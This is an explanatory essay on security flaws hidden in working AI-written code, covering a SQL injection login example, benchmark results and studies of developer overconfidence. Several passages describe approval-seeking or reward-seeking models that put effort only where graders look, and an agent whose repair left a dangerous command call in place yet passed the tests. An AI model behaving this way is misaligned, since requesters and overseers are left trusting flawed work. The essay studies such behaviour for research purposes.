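# Hidden security defects in AI-written code as evidence of what models aim at

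## Why a flaw the requester cannot see might show what a model aims at

AI coding assistants are language models that turn a written request into working software. Early ones completed the line a programmer was typing. Many now work as coding agents, which read a project's files, write code and run commands over many steps. The requester (the person who asked, whether or not they can program) may never open the code. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) observe in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* that requesters who work this way check whether the software functions but rarely read the code.

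Software can do everything its requester asked and still contain a vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the owner did not intend. Researchers have found vulnerabilities in AI-written code often enough that counting them has become a field of its own. Most are hidden defects, which do not show when the requester runs the program normally, unlike visible defects such as a crash or a wrong total. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) point out in *CWEval* that people easily spot and discard code that does not work but often miss a vulnerability in working code, especially if they are not security specialists.

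Hidden defects can help show what a model's behaviour is directed at, a question that extends beyond computer security. Suppose one assistant's behaviour serves the requester's interests and another's serves only to win the requester's approval. If the requester can judge the whole result, both assistants produce the same work, because good work wins approval. Their work differs only where it can be bad without looking bad. A security hole in a working program is one such case, and researchers can check thousands of programs for holes automatically. However, a hidden flaw also has several more ordinary explanations.

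### A login function with a hole in it

Suppose a requester asks for a function that logs users in by name and password. The program keeps its users in a database and queries it in SQL, the standard language for databases. In the programming language Python, a model might write this:

```python
def log_in(db, name, digest):
    query = ("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name +
             "' AND digest = '" + digest + "'")
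    return db.execute(query).fetchone()
```

Another part of the program computes `digest`, a scrambled form of the password. The function puts the name and the digest directly into one line of SQL, sends it to the database and returns the matching user's record number, or nothing if no user matches.

The weak point is the quotation marks. The database can tell where the name ends only by the closing quotation mark, and anyone filling in the login form can type one. If somebody enters `alice' --` as the name and any nonsense as the password, the database receives this:

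```sql
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' --' AND digest = '...'
```

Two hyphens begin a comment in SQL, so the database ignores the password check that follows them on the same line, and the attacker gets into Alice's account.

Programmers call this SQL injection. Text from outside reaches the database as part of a command when it should arrive as plain data. The reference description is *CWE-89*, entry 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of types of software weakness, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Attackers can do more with this flaw than log in as somebody else. In MITRE's examples, one line of typed text makes a search return every user's items, and another deletes the whole table.

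The safe version looks like this:

```python
def log_in(db, name, digest):
    query = "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND digest = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name, digest)).fetchone()
```

The question marks are placeholders. The program fixes the command first and passes the values separately, so the database looks for a user whose name is literally `alice' --` and finds none. This technique is the first defence listed in the *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, and Python's *sqlite3* documentation also recommends it. It takes no more code than the unsafe version, so code length doesn't explain why a model would write the unsafe one.

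Here is how the two versions behave:

| Name and password entered | Unsafe version | Safe version |
|---|---|---|
| alice, right password | logs in | logs in |
| alice, wrong password | refuses | refuses |
| a name not in the database | refuses | refuses |
| `alice' --`, any password | logs in as Alice | refuses |
| O'Reilly, right password | stops with an error | logs in |

A requester trying out the new login page would probably try the first three rows and be satisfied with either version. The last row shows that whether a flaw is hidden depends on what people happen to try as well as on the code. An apostrophe in an ordinary name also breaks the unsafe query, a problem MITRE illustrates with the same surname, so a single O'Reilly among the test users would have exposed the defect.

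### How researchers find what the requester misses

The first three rows of the table amount to functional tests, which automatically check that a program does what was asked. The fourth is a security test, which automatically checks that the program resists misuse, often by replaying an attack. Peng and colleagues built their benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, around pairs like the two login functions. Each of its 119 tasks comes with a reference solution that passes both kinds of test and at least one other solution that passes the functional tests but fails on security. The pair shows that the flaw is real and that a programmer can fix it without losing any of the requested function.

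Wu and colleagues apply the same logic to vulnerabilities from real software. They accept a set of tests only if the functional tests pass on both the vulnerable and the repaired code, so the functional tests do not detect the vulnerability. The security test must fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the repaired code.

Static analysis takes less work because a tool scans the source code for known dangerous patterns without running it. The tool can scan any amount of code, but it matches patterns without checking their consequences. Peng and colleagues describe a scanning rule for careless checks of web addresses that flags two faulty programs, misses two others that differ only slightly, and flags a safe one. A defect rate from a scanner and one from replayed attacks therefore measure different things, even if both are called "vulnerable code".

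*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) puts code through four levels of checking: whether it parses, whether it passes functional tests, whether a scanner flags it, and whether an attacker could plausibly exploit it. Code can pass the functional tests and still be insecure. In one case, an agent had to repair a program that built operating-system commands out of external input. It limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. The code still passed the tests, because they contained only harmless input.

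Security tests alone would mislead in the opposite direction, since a program that does nothing is safe. The most informative figure is therefore usually the functional-and-secure rate, the share of all tasks on which the code passes both kinds of test. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, track the functionality-security gap, which is the share of code that works minus the functional-and-secure rate. This is the share of code that a satisfied requester would use but an attacker could break.

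### How a coding model is made

The competing explanations appeal to different stages of a model's training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge amount of writing, including public code. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from the group that builds the Chinese company Alibaba's models, gives one of the more detailed public accounts. The model it describes was trained on code in 370 programming languages from GitHub, the main public site for sharing software, including about 600 billion word fragments from whole projects. This training has no built-in preference for secure code, because when a programmer left a security hole, the correct prediction includes it.

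The model is then trained on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of several answers is better. These judgements may come from people or from a second model that stands in for them. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, a judging model ranked candidate answers on qualities such as factual accuracy, usefulness and conversational style. Ordinary users can also act as raters. Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how the team extracts training signals from the feedback that users give a coding agent as they work.

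The third ingredient is reinforcement learning, training that makes outputs more likely when they score well. For code, the score usually comes from automatic tests. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards as a standard stage in training coding agents. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), for example, the reward for a coding task is 1 if a set of tests hidden from the model passes at the end, and 0 otherwise.

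Under such a scheme, both versions of the login function earn 1 if the hidden tests check only function and none of them uses a name with an apostrophe, such as O'Reilly. The reward then favours neither version, so whatever habit the model brought from pretraining survives. To favour the insecure version, the scheme would need something more, such as a functional test that expects the program to accept an input that a strict safety check rejects.

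In their work on rewards, the Qwen researchers say that every automatic check is a stand-in for what people want, and that unit tests (small functional tests of single parts of a program) cover only a small part of that. But part of the reinforcement learning for Qwen3-Coder-Next consisted of writing secure code and repairing vulnerabilities, with checks on both function and security. It is still unclear how well this training carries over to an ordinary request for a login page.

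### Four explanations for one function

A model's target is what its behaviour is in effect directed at, such as the literal request, the requester's interests or a grader's approval. Having a target in this sense doesn't require consciousness or wishes. A thermostat has one too, which could be the temperature of the room or the reading of the sensor. The two normally agree, but if someone holds a candle under the sensor in a cold room, the heating goes off, which shows that the target is the sensor's reading.

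Four explanations of the unsafe login function are in play.

The model may be reproducing insecure patterns it learned from public code, which contains many of them. OWASP, for example, describes SQL injection flaws as very common.

The model may lack the knowledge or skill to avoid the flaw. Either it never learned about the weakness, or it can describe the weakness when asked but fails to recognise it while coding. If so, the model could well be aiming to serve the requester's interests and failing.

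A model that writes insecure code may be doing only what was asked. If someone requests a login function and doesn't mention attackers, code that logs people in meets the request. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) starts from the related premise that when the person leaves out the security requirement, the model's default behavior goes into the product.

The behaviour may instead be approval-seeking, meaning that the model aims for a user or grader to judge the work good, whether or not it is. If training rewarded only what graders could see, the model was never rewarded for taking care over the rest, and so put its effort into the visible parts.

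All four explanations predict the same three lines of Python. Collecting ten thousand login functions and reporting the share with the hole doesn't help either, because none of the explanations fixes that share in advance. If it were 40% (an invented figure), someone who favors copying could assume that about 40% of comparable public code has the flaw, and someone who favors ignorance could assume that the model overlooks the danger 40% of the time. Under the other two explanations, 40% would be how often the model's default is unsafe, or how often graders let the hole through. All four could accommodate a figure of 90% just as easily.

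The same point has a standard form in probability theory. For two explanations A and B,

odds of A over B after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true).

When both explanations make the observed rate about equally likely, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change. The usual way of measuring the rate makes the explanations harder to tell apart. Peng and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both deliberately leave security out of their requests, to imitate a requester who does not think of it. This is a sensible way to find out what such a requester will get, but it means that a model that does only what was asked can easily fail, as can a model that does not know any better.

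The explanations can also be true together. A model might copy a habit from public code and keep it because no grader ever marked it down. Training on partial views would then matter a great deal, but the model would not be seeking anyone's approval. It is seeking approval only if its behaviour would change if the grader could see more or preferred something else.

An experiment to distinguish between these explanations therefore has to vary one condition, hold the rest fixed, and measure whether the defect rate changes. If a security reminder, a sentence in the request asking for secure code, eliminated nearly all the defects, lack of knowledge could not have been their main cause. If defects became rarer specifically in the parts of a program that somebody was going to inspect, that would support approval-seeking, because copying and ignorance give no reason to expect this pattern. *Measuring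 Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses this idea to define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader prefers.

Changing only one condition is hard. Adding the sentence "a security expert will review this code" to the request gives the model information about who will look, but it also strongly hints that security is part of the job, so even a model that does only what was asked would write safer code. The researchers who studied reward-seeking avoid this problem by keeping the grader's preferences out of the request. They instil beliefs about those preferences beforehand, by further training the model on invented documents that describe what two different authorities prefer, so the wording of the task can stay the same.

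## How often working AI-written code is insecure

Researchers need to know the defect rate in ordinary use before they can test whether changing one condition affects it. Published rates range from about 3% to more than 80%. Some of that spread comes from differences between models, but much more comes from which tasks researchers chose and how they looked for flaws.

### Tasks that invite a flaw

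The best-known early figure comes from *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), in which Hammond Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, one of the first widely used coding assistants. They wrote 89 scenarios for Copilot to complete, and about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. Wu and colleagues, who cite the figure, note that Pearce's team judged the code partly with CodeQL, a static analysis tool, and partly by reading it.

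The team built its scenarios around weaknesses that MITRE ranks among the most dangerous. Each one led up to a point where a programmer could easily go wrong, such as a database query that needs a value from a user. The 40% is the rate at such points. For code in general, the rate also depends on how often these points occur:

share of tasks that end in a vulnerability = share of tasks with an opening for one × share of those openings where the model goes wrong.

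A function that only sorts a list of dates can't contain a SQL injection vulnerability, even if its author is careless. If vulnerabilities were possible in one task in ten (an invented figure), a model that introduced one in 40% of those tasks would produce vulnerable code in only 4% of all its tasks.

A whole application is more likely to be insecure than a single function, because it has many places where a mistake could let an attacker in, and the attacker needs only one. With five such places and an independent 40% chance of a mistake at each, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. So the 40% figure is compatible with most functions being harmless and most applications being open to attack. Researchers still have good reason to pick risky scenarios, since otherwise they would have to search through a lot of harmless code to find defects. Most of the later studies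 also use risky scenarios.

### One test repeated for over a year

Veracode, a company that sells security scanning, has been running the same kind of test on new models since July 2025. According to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), the test has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four types of weakness. In each task, the model has to complete a function from a comment that describes what the function should do but gives no security guidance. A programmer could write the function safely or unsafely.

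The four types are SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection. Weak cryptography includes protecting data with a method that attackers have long known how to break. In cross-site scripting, a program puts a user's text into a web page without neutralising it, so an attacker's text can run as a program in another visitor's browser. In log injection, a program writes a user's text unfiltered to its log file, so an attacker can forge entries. Veracode checks the code with its own static analysis tool, and code passes if the tool finds no such flaw.

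Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, a blogger's close reading of the latest results, lists the pass rates for July and October. They continue Veracode's spring figures with little change, except in the average:

| Edition | Average | SQL injection | Weak cryptography | Cross-site scripting | Log injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | 55% | 82% | 86% | 15% | 13% |
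| July 2026 | 56% | 83% | 87% | 15% | 12% |
| October 2026 | 62% | 84% | 87% | 18% | 13% |

The best models score well above the average. In October 2026, Veracode (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol shared first place with 73%, which it called a record, up from 68%. But a year earlier, Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, and Veracode's *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026) lists the drop from 72% to 68% as a sign that the best models had got worse. The top score has therefore risen by only one point in a year, and one task in a set of 80 is worth 1.25 points.

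Individual companies' models scored higher in October than in July. eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* put Claude Opus 4.8 at 62% in July, and Opus 5.5 scored 73% in October. OpenAI went from 68% with GPT-5.5 to 73% with GPT-6-Sol. These gains may be real, but the test has only 80 tasks. If those were a random sample of such tasks, a score of 73% would have a margin of error of about ten points.

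The rise in the average is harder to interpret. Vonk points out that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so part of the rise may come from stronger models joining the list. The July models scored low, with six of the eleven between 50% and 53% in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026).

The figures are also inconsistent. If every combination of language and weakness has five tasks, the average of the four weakness rates should equal the overall average. In October the four rates average 50%, but the headline figure is 62%, and Vonk found no explanation in Veracode's post. The spring figures have a smaller gap, 49% against 55%. Perhaps the breakdowns include older models that the headline figure leaves out. Whatever the reason, a shift of a few points in this series is weak evidence.

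The differences between the table's columns are far too large for such problems to explain. Models pass about 85% of the time on SQL injection and cryptography, and about 15% of the time on cross-site scripting and log injection, so an average of 50% or 60% describes neither group. If Veracode had tested only the two easier types, the same models would have looked fairly safe. The headline rate depends heavily on which four weaknesses the company picked from the hundreds in MITRE's catalogue. It also depends on the programming languages tested. In spring, the models passed 29% of the Java tasks and between 57% and 62% in the other three languages.

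Veracode has a commercial interest in the result. Vonk reports that the company's October post concludes that a mid-priced model combined with Veracode's scanner beats a top model without checks. This interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, and Veracode has published both flattering and unflattering results for the same vendors. But the method has the usual limits of static analysis.

The pass rates also don't measure whether the code works. Veracode compares them with the share of code that is free of syntax errors, which is now close to 100%, but code without syntax errors can still compute the wrong thing. The series shows how often models introduce four well-known kinds of vulnerability when the prompt doesn't warn about them. Researchers have to run the code to find out how often working code is insecure.

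### Attacks on working programs

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, did this with SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks from real Python projects. They looked for past changes in which programmers had fixed a known vulnerability and added tests for it. For each one, they took the version just before the fix and had an agent remove the whole feature that contained the flaw, such as a function that verifies passwords. Another agent then wrote a request for the missing feature, without any security guidance.

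The agent has to rebuild the feature inside the project. Projects average 236,000 lines of code. The project's older tests check that the feature works, and the tests that came with the repair check that it is secure. Zhao and colleagues checked both sets of tests by running them on the vulnerable and repaired versions, much as Wu and colleagues did. Reference solutions average 175 lines, about 30 of them from the security repair, so these tasks require much more than adding two placeholders to a query.

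Of the 12 combinations of model and agent software that they tried, the best was Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025, running in a program called SWE-Agent. It produced working code for 57% of the tasks, but code that was both functional and secure for only 11.8%. The vulnerable share of its working code follows from these two figures:

vulnerable share of working code = 1 − (functional-and-secure rate ÷ functional rate) = 1 − (11.8 ÷ 57) ≈ 79%.

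About 106 of the 186 solutions worked, and 22 of those were also secure. The other 84 would have satisfied a requester who tried out the feature, but they would have left a known type of vulnerability in the project.

This figure may be somewhat too high. Programmers who repair a flaw write tests for their own repair, and such a test can reject a different solution that is just as safe. Zhao and colleagues read every security test to check for this and rewrote those that depended too closely on one solution. But Wu and colleagues inspected some of the public test code and found a test for the web framework Django that checks whether the program calls a particular protective function, so a program protected in another way might fail.

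Wu and colleagues published their own benchmark, LSCBench, in October 2026. They required every security test to attack the running program from outside and observe what happens. To check the tests, they pasted the text of the repair into the vulnerable code as comments, which have no effect when the program runs. If this code passed a security test, the test was evidently matching text, and they dropped the task.

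LSCBench has 150 scenarios, each based on a real vulnerability, in seven programming languages. Each scenario comes in three sizes, which makes 450 tasks. The agent fills in the missing functions, writes the affected files, or rebuilds a larger part of the project. The agents have no network access, so they cannot look up the original software or its fix.

In one scenario, a web application attaches storage to a server by running the operating system's `mount` command with paths from its database. The specification describes the command but leaves open how the program should start it. Claude Fable 5 and three other models passed the parts of the command as a list, so the system treats a path only as a path. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 joined the parts into one line of text for the shell, the program that interprets typed commands.

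The security test stores a path that ends in a semicolon followed by a second command. The list version treats the whole text as a path and doesn't run the second command, but the shell version does. All six programs pass the functional tests, and a requester who attached ordinary storage would see no difference.

Wu and colleagues report the first two columns of figures below, and the third follows from the same formula as before:

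| Model | Functional | Functional and secure | Vulnerable share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82% |

Kimi-K3 finished the most tasks and had the highest share of vulnerable code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro finished far fewer than the rest, yet its working code was vulnerable about as often as that of Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3. Because DeepSeek-V4-Pro might have completed only the easier tasks, Wu and colleagues also compared the models on the 271 tasks for which all six produced working code. The vulnerable share on those tasks ranged from 72% to 83%, almost exactly as before. Among these models, the ability to write working code was a poor guide to whether the code was secure,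 though six models are too few to establish a firm rule.

The functional rate falls as the tasks get bigger, but the functional-and-secure rate holds up better. For GPT-5.6-Sol, the functional-and-secure rate rises from 20% when the model fills in functions to 31% when it rebuilds a larger part of the project. Taking more steps didn't help security. Claude Fable 5 secured the most tasks of the six models while taking the fewest steps per task, and for most models the secure solutions took about as many steps as the vulnerable ones.

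The best single model produced a functional and secure solution for 113 of the 450 tasks, and at least one of the six models did so for 198. Success was also inconsistent, as even Claude Fable 5 avoided the same vulnerability at all three sizes in only 12% of the scenarios.

These rates are higher than we should expect in ordinary programming because of how the tasks were selected. For the 115 scenarios that come from published vulnerabilities, Wu and colleagues ranked the candidates by the number of files and lines in the repair and by the size of the project, then took the hardest first. Every task also has an opening for an attack. For a simple request, such as a page of holiday photos, the chance of a security hole should be lower than 75%.

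On the other hand, the security tests can understate insecurity because they look for only one known vulnerability per scenario. A program that avoids that vulnerability but introduces another still counts as secure. The results also depend on the mix of weaknesses tested, as Veracode's do. Functional-and-secure rates ranged from 34% for memory errors to under 1% for information leaks. The results apply only to requests that don't mention security, since adding a one-sentence security reminder substantially raised the rate for three of the four models that Wu and colleagues retested.

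Several of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model is one of the six and also helped write the tests and specifications. The model ranked in the middle, which gives no sign of favouritism.

The figures from SusVibes (79%) and LSCBench (72% to 82%) are similar, but they don't show whether models have improved, because LSCBench tested much newer models on a different and deliberately hard set of tasks. Claude Fable 5 may well do better than Claude 4 Sonnet on SusVibes.

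### How people compare

Every SusVibes task is based on a feature that a programmer once wrote insecurely, and most LSCBench tasks likewise come from published vulnerabilities in software that people wrote. A model that scores 12% or 25% on such tasks is not necessarily better at writing secure code than the original programmers, who score zero because the tasks were selected from their mistakes.

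This does not follow, because selecting tasks that one side failed makes the other side look better. Suppose two equally careful teams write the same 100 features, and each independently leaves a security hole in 30 of them. If both teams are then tested only on the 30 features where the first team failed, the first team scores 0% and the second about 70%, although they are equally good.

The models score far below 70% on such tasks. They may be more careless than the second team in this example, or nearly everybody, people and models alike, may get these features wrong. The benchmarks cannot show which explanation is right. To find out, researchers would have to give a new group of programmers the same requests and grade their work with the same tests.

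Everyday work provides another human baseline. Programmers usually propose a change to a shared project as a pull request, which the project's maintainers review before accepting it. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared pull requests by five coding agents with pull requests that people made in the same popular GitHub projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Kraishan searched the lines added in 8,933 of them for eight kinds of dangerous pattern, including SQL commands assembled from pieces of text.

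At least one such pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the people's. Much of the difference came from passwords and access keys left in the code, which were in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the people's. These rates are much lower than the benchmarks' partly because many pull requests only change a label or a layout, which leaves little chance of introducing a security defect.

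They are also lower because the search could find only flaws that leave a recognisable pattern in the code. If a program never checks who may see a document, for instance, there is no suspicious line to match. Pattern matching can also produce many false alarms. While developing the search, Kraishan found that one pattern, meant to catch careless file access, also matched ordinary lines that load other parts of a program. This inflated the count for that weakness roughly 150-fold until the pattern was corrected.

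Suspicious patterns appeared in 9.5% of pull requests from Anthropic's Claude Code, about twice the human rate, but in only 1.6% of those from Cursor, another agent. However, a typical Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for a person's, and longer changes have more room for a suspicious line. Per line, the difference between Claude Code and people was negligible. The Claude Code rate is also based on only 241 pull requests, about 23 of which had a suspicious pattern.

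People chose which jobs to give to an agent, perhaps the simpler ones, and may have corrected the result before submitting it. Kraishan's comparison is good evidence that agents did not add many crude security mistakes to popular projects in that period. It provides little evidence about how an unsupervised agent's code would compare, or about the subtler flaws that SusVibes and LSCBench test for.

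In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared human and AI code written for the same tasks. They collected 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C, and had AI models write their own version of each from its short description. In Python and Java, static analysis flagged more security problems in the models' code than in the human code, and more severe ones. C programmers manage memory by hand, and a mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite data. But in C, static analysis flagged more of the severe memory problems in the human code.

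The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones. This makes the Python and Java results more striking, since the models' code had more findings despite being shorter. It may also explain part of the result for C, because a shorter function has fewer places for a memory error. The comparison is inexact because functions in mature projects often handle cases that their descriptions never mention, and the models were given only the descriptions. The direction of the gap depends on the language, so these data do not support a general claim that models write less secure code than people.

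Most of the models in this comparison are now fairly old. As a check, Improta and colleagues gave 600 tasks to the much newer Claude Opus 4.8, and their scanner flagged possible security defects in its code for roughly a third of them. The tasks came from the functions that caused the most problems in the main study, so the rate for a typical function is probably lower.

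## How far developers overrate the security of assisted code

A vulnerability does less harm if the person who requested the code spots it before the software is used. The benchmarks skip this step, because nobody reads the model's code before the security test. Several research teams have included it by giving programmers a task with or without an AI assistant, inspecting the code they hand in, and sometimes asking how secure they believe it is.

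### Five tasks at Stanford

The common claim that AI assistants make developers overconfident goes back to *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with 47 participants from two American universities and four companies. Two thirds were undergraduates and 15% were professionals. The researchers randomly gave 33 of them codex-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model for writing code, which they could query in a side window. The other 14 had no assistant. Everyone could search the web, had up to two hours, and knew that the problems concerned security.

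Perry and colleagues scored five tasks, after dropping a sixth because its wording was too vague. Two raters graded every answer by hand. Their grades give these shares of each group:

| Task | Language | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without | Correct and secure, with assistant | Correct and secure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | Python | 21% | 43% | 21% | 43% |
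| Sign a message | Python | 3% | 21% | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one folder | Python | 12% | 29% | 6% | 21% |
| Add an entry to a database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% | 24% | 43% |
| Turn a number into text with commas | C | 21% | 14% | 0% | 7% |

The assistant often supplied code that worked but broke a security rule. In the folder task, its code typically checked only that a file path began with `/safedir`. A path such as `/safedir/../private` passes that check but leads out of the folder, because two dots mean "go up one level". In the database task, its code often pasted the values straight into the SQL command, as the unsafe login function did.

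In the signing task, the assistant gave one participant code that was missing a library import. The participant worked out the missing line from the error messages, wrote some tests, which passed, and submitted the code, which was insecure. The most common flaw in this task was a poor source of random numbers, which a test that only checks whether signing works would not reveal.

The C task gave no clear result. The assistant often answered in JavaScript or Go, and participants never copied its output directly. Some also solved an easier version of the task, such as printing the number, which left less room for security mistakes.

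All of these differences come from small groups. In a comparison group of 14, one person is 7%. For the database task, Perry and colleagues write that 36% of the assisted group and 7% of the unassisted group left a SQL injection hole, but their table of results puts the unassisted figure at 21%. The gap is statistically significant only with the lower number. When they combined all five tasks and adjusted for programming experience, student status and security classes, access to the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer (p = 0.056). If the assistant made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about 6% of the time, just above the conventional 5% limit. So the experiment gives fairly good evidence that this assistant made security worse on such tasks, but a poor estimate of how much.

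### Who was overconfident, and by how much

After the tasks, participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I think I solved this task securely" for each one. The assisted group's average rating was higher than the unassisted group's on all five tasks, although its answers were less often secure on four of them. This overconfidence finding is a comparison of group averages, so it doesn't mean that a typical assisted participant felt sure of the answer.

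Perry and colleagues also compared only the people whose answers were insecure. For encryption, those with the assistant gave an average rating of 3.5, and those without it gave 2.0. This 1.5-point gap is the clearest figure for the size of the effect, but it is fragile. The researchers graded the encryption answers of 17 assisted participants and only two unassisted ones as insecure, so if the comparison used those grades, the 2.0 is the average of two people's ratings. They report no significance test for the ratings.

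Participants who had the assistant also rated how much they trusted it to produce secure code. In the folder task, the average rating was 4.0 among those whose answers were insecure and 1.5 among those whose answers were secure. Distrust may have made people check more carefully, or people who knew more about security may have both trusted the assistant less and written better code. On most tasks, participants with security experience copied less of its output. In the database task, they copied about 7% of its answers, while the others copied 25%. One participant who was unsure whether a key had to be a prime number said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now".

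Participants who wrote safer code tended to specify the task clearly, give the assistant the opening line of the function it should complete, or include smaller helper functions. Many participants used the assistant's last output as their next prompt, but this was much less common among the prompts that led to secure answers. Of the secure answers, 87% differed substantially from anything the assistant had written.

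Participants also differed in whether they adjusted the temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's output is. In the encryption task, 20% of those who adjusted it gave insecure answers, compared with 70% of those who left it alone. The setting itself may have helped, but people who experiment with settings may also be better programmers. Perry and colleagues did not assign any of these habits at random, so they can't separate the two explanations. Only 1% of all prompts mentioned security, even though every participant knew it was the subject.

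### A smaller effect in C

In *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues found much less harm. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C. A randomly chosen half worked with code-cushman-001, a less powerful OpenAI model that suggested the next few lines as they typed. Three researchers together read every submission, without knowing which group it came from, and marked each security-relevant bug.

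Sandoval and colleagues used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a treatment's side effects stay within a tolerable limit. They set the limit in advance at a 10% increase in severe weaknesses per line of code. The test ruled out a larger increase for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly failed to do so for functions that also passed the functional tests (p = 0.06). The measured rate was up to 22% lower in the assisted group.

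Part of that advantage comes from counting per line, since assisted students wrote more lines (281 on average, compared with 248). The assisted group did slightly worse per working function, averaging 2.24 severe weaknesses compared with 2.14 for the unassisted group. The difference is small by either measure, and both groups wrote very insecure code.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their different results. Most of the Stanford tasks depended on one or two decisions, such as which library to use or how to build a query, and an assistant that suggests the wrong one can make the whole answer insecure. In C, students often make memory mistakes even without help, and Perry and colleagues found no clear harm on their C task either. The students in *Lost at C* also relied less on the model. They wrote 60% of their code and 63% of its bugs themselves.

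The suggestions still introduced some flaws. Sandoval and colleagues traced one bug in which the program keeps using memory after freeing it. For 17 of the 24 students they traced, the bug first appeared in a suggestion from the model. But the final questionnaire covered only the students' backgrounds, and the researchers never asked them how secure they thought their code was, so *Lost at C* neither supports nor contradicts the overconfidence finding.

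### Professionals with newer assistants

Both experiments tested mostly students, using models that are now very old. For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 professional developers through a freelancing site. Each did one Java task with GitHub Copilot, then running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another without it. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to count the unread messages in a Gmail account using OAuth, a standard that lets a program access someone's data without learning their password. The researchers told participants that the code would be judged on both function and security.

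Copilot helped people write working code. Everyone completed the connection task, taking 14 minutes on average with Copilot and 26 without. In the harder OAuth task, 20 of 22 developers succeeded with Copilot and 10 of 22 without.

Security did not improve significantly, and no program in either condition was fully secure. None of the connection programs, for example, checked that the server's certificate, its digital proof of identity, carried the right server name. An attacker could therefore pose as the server and read the traffic. The missing check is a typical hidden defect because the connection works just as well without it.

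Most developers nevertheless believed that they had solved the task securely. The published percentages work out to 31 of 44 answers agreeing that they had, both with Copilot and without it. Developers recognised that their code was insecure in three cases with Copilot and eight without, but Copilot had no statistically significant effect on these ratings.

Professionals overrated their code about as much without AI as with it. This suggests that much of the overconfidence exists before an assistant gets involved, though it doesn't refute Perry and colleagues, who studied a different model and less experienced people. But since every program failed the researchers' strict standard, the ratings can't show whether these developers would have felt more confident about a secure program.

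Only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. One told it to act as a security expert and received a program that accepted any certificate, with a note to replace that part before real use. When the developer asked it to double-check, Copilot fixed the problem. After the experiment, Mousavi and colleagues added a request for a security review to 38 saved conversations. Copilot then corrected 13 of 14 cases where the program could fall back on outdated encryption, and 42% of the missing name checks. In the OAuth programs, it recommended safer storage for secrets but overlooked several other flaws.

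A larger experiment found higher average security scores with AI assistance, but the differences were not statistically significant. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 freelance developers to build a small website with user accounts and to pay attention to security. One group worked without AI, another used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. Among the working programs, the average scores were 1.81, 2.07 and 2.26 out of 5, respectively.

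Gemini seems to have helped most with storing passwords. 40% of the group without AI stored them insecurely, compared with about 19% of those with Gemini. It made almost no difference to a flaw that lets another website trick a logged-in user's browser into sending commands, which more than 90% of the programs had in all three groups. Jost and colleagues also found that developers' ratings of their own security skills did not predict how secure their code was, although years of programming experience weakly did.

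The evidence on whether assistants make people's code less secure is mixed. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) describes the findings as fragmented and dependent on study design. In a smaller experiment that Mousavi and colleagues summarise, Asare and colleagues found that Copilot users wrote more secure code on complex problems, but that Copilot had no significant effect on simpler ones. The evidence that developers overrate the security of their finished code is more consistent, but it comes from only two of these experiments.

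### When an agent writes the code

Coding agents make it even easier to accept code without reading it. For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, a coding agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first request, although they had just been discussing it.

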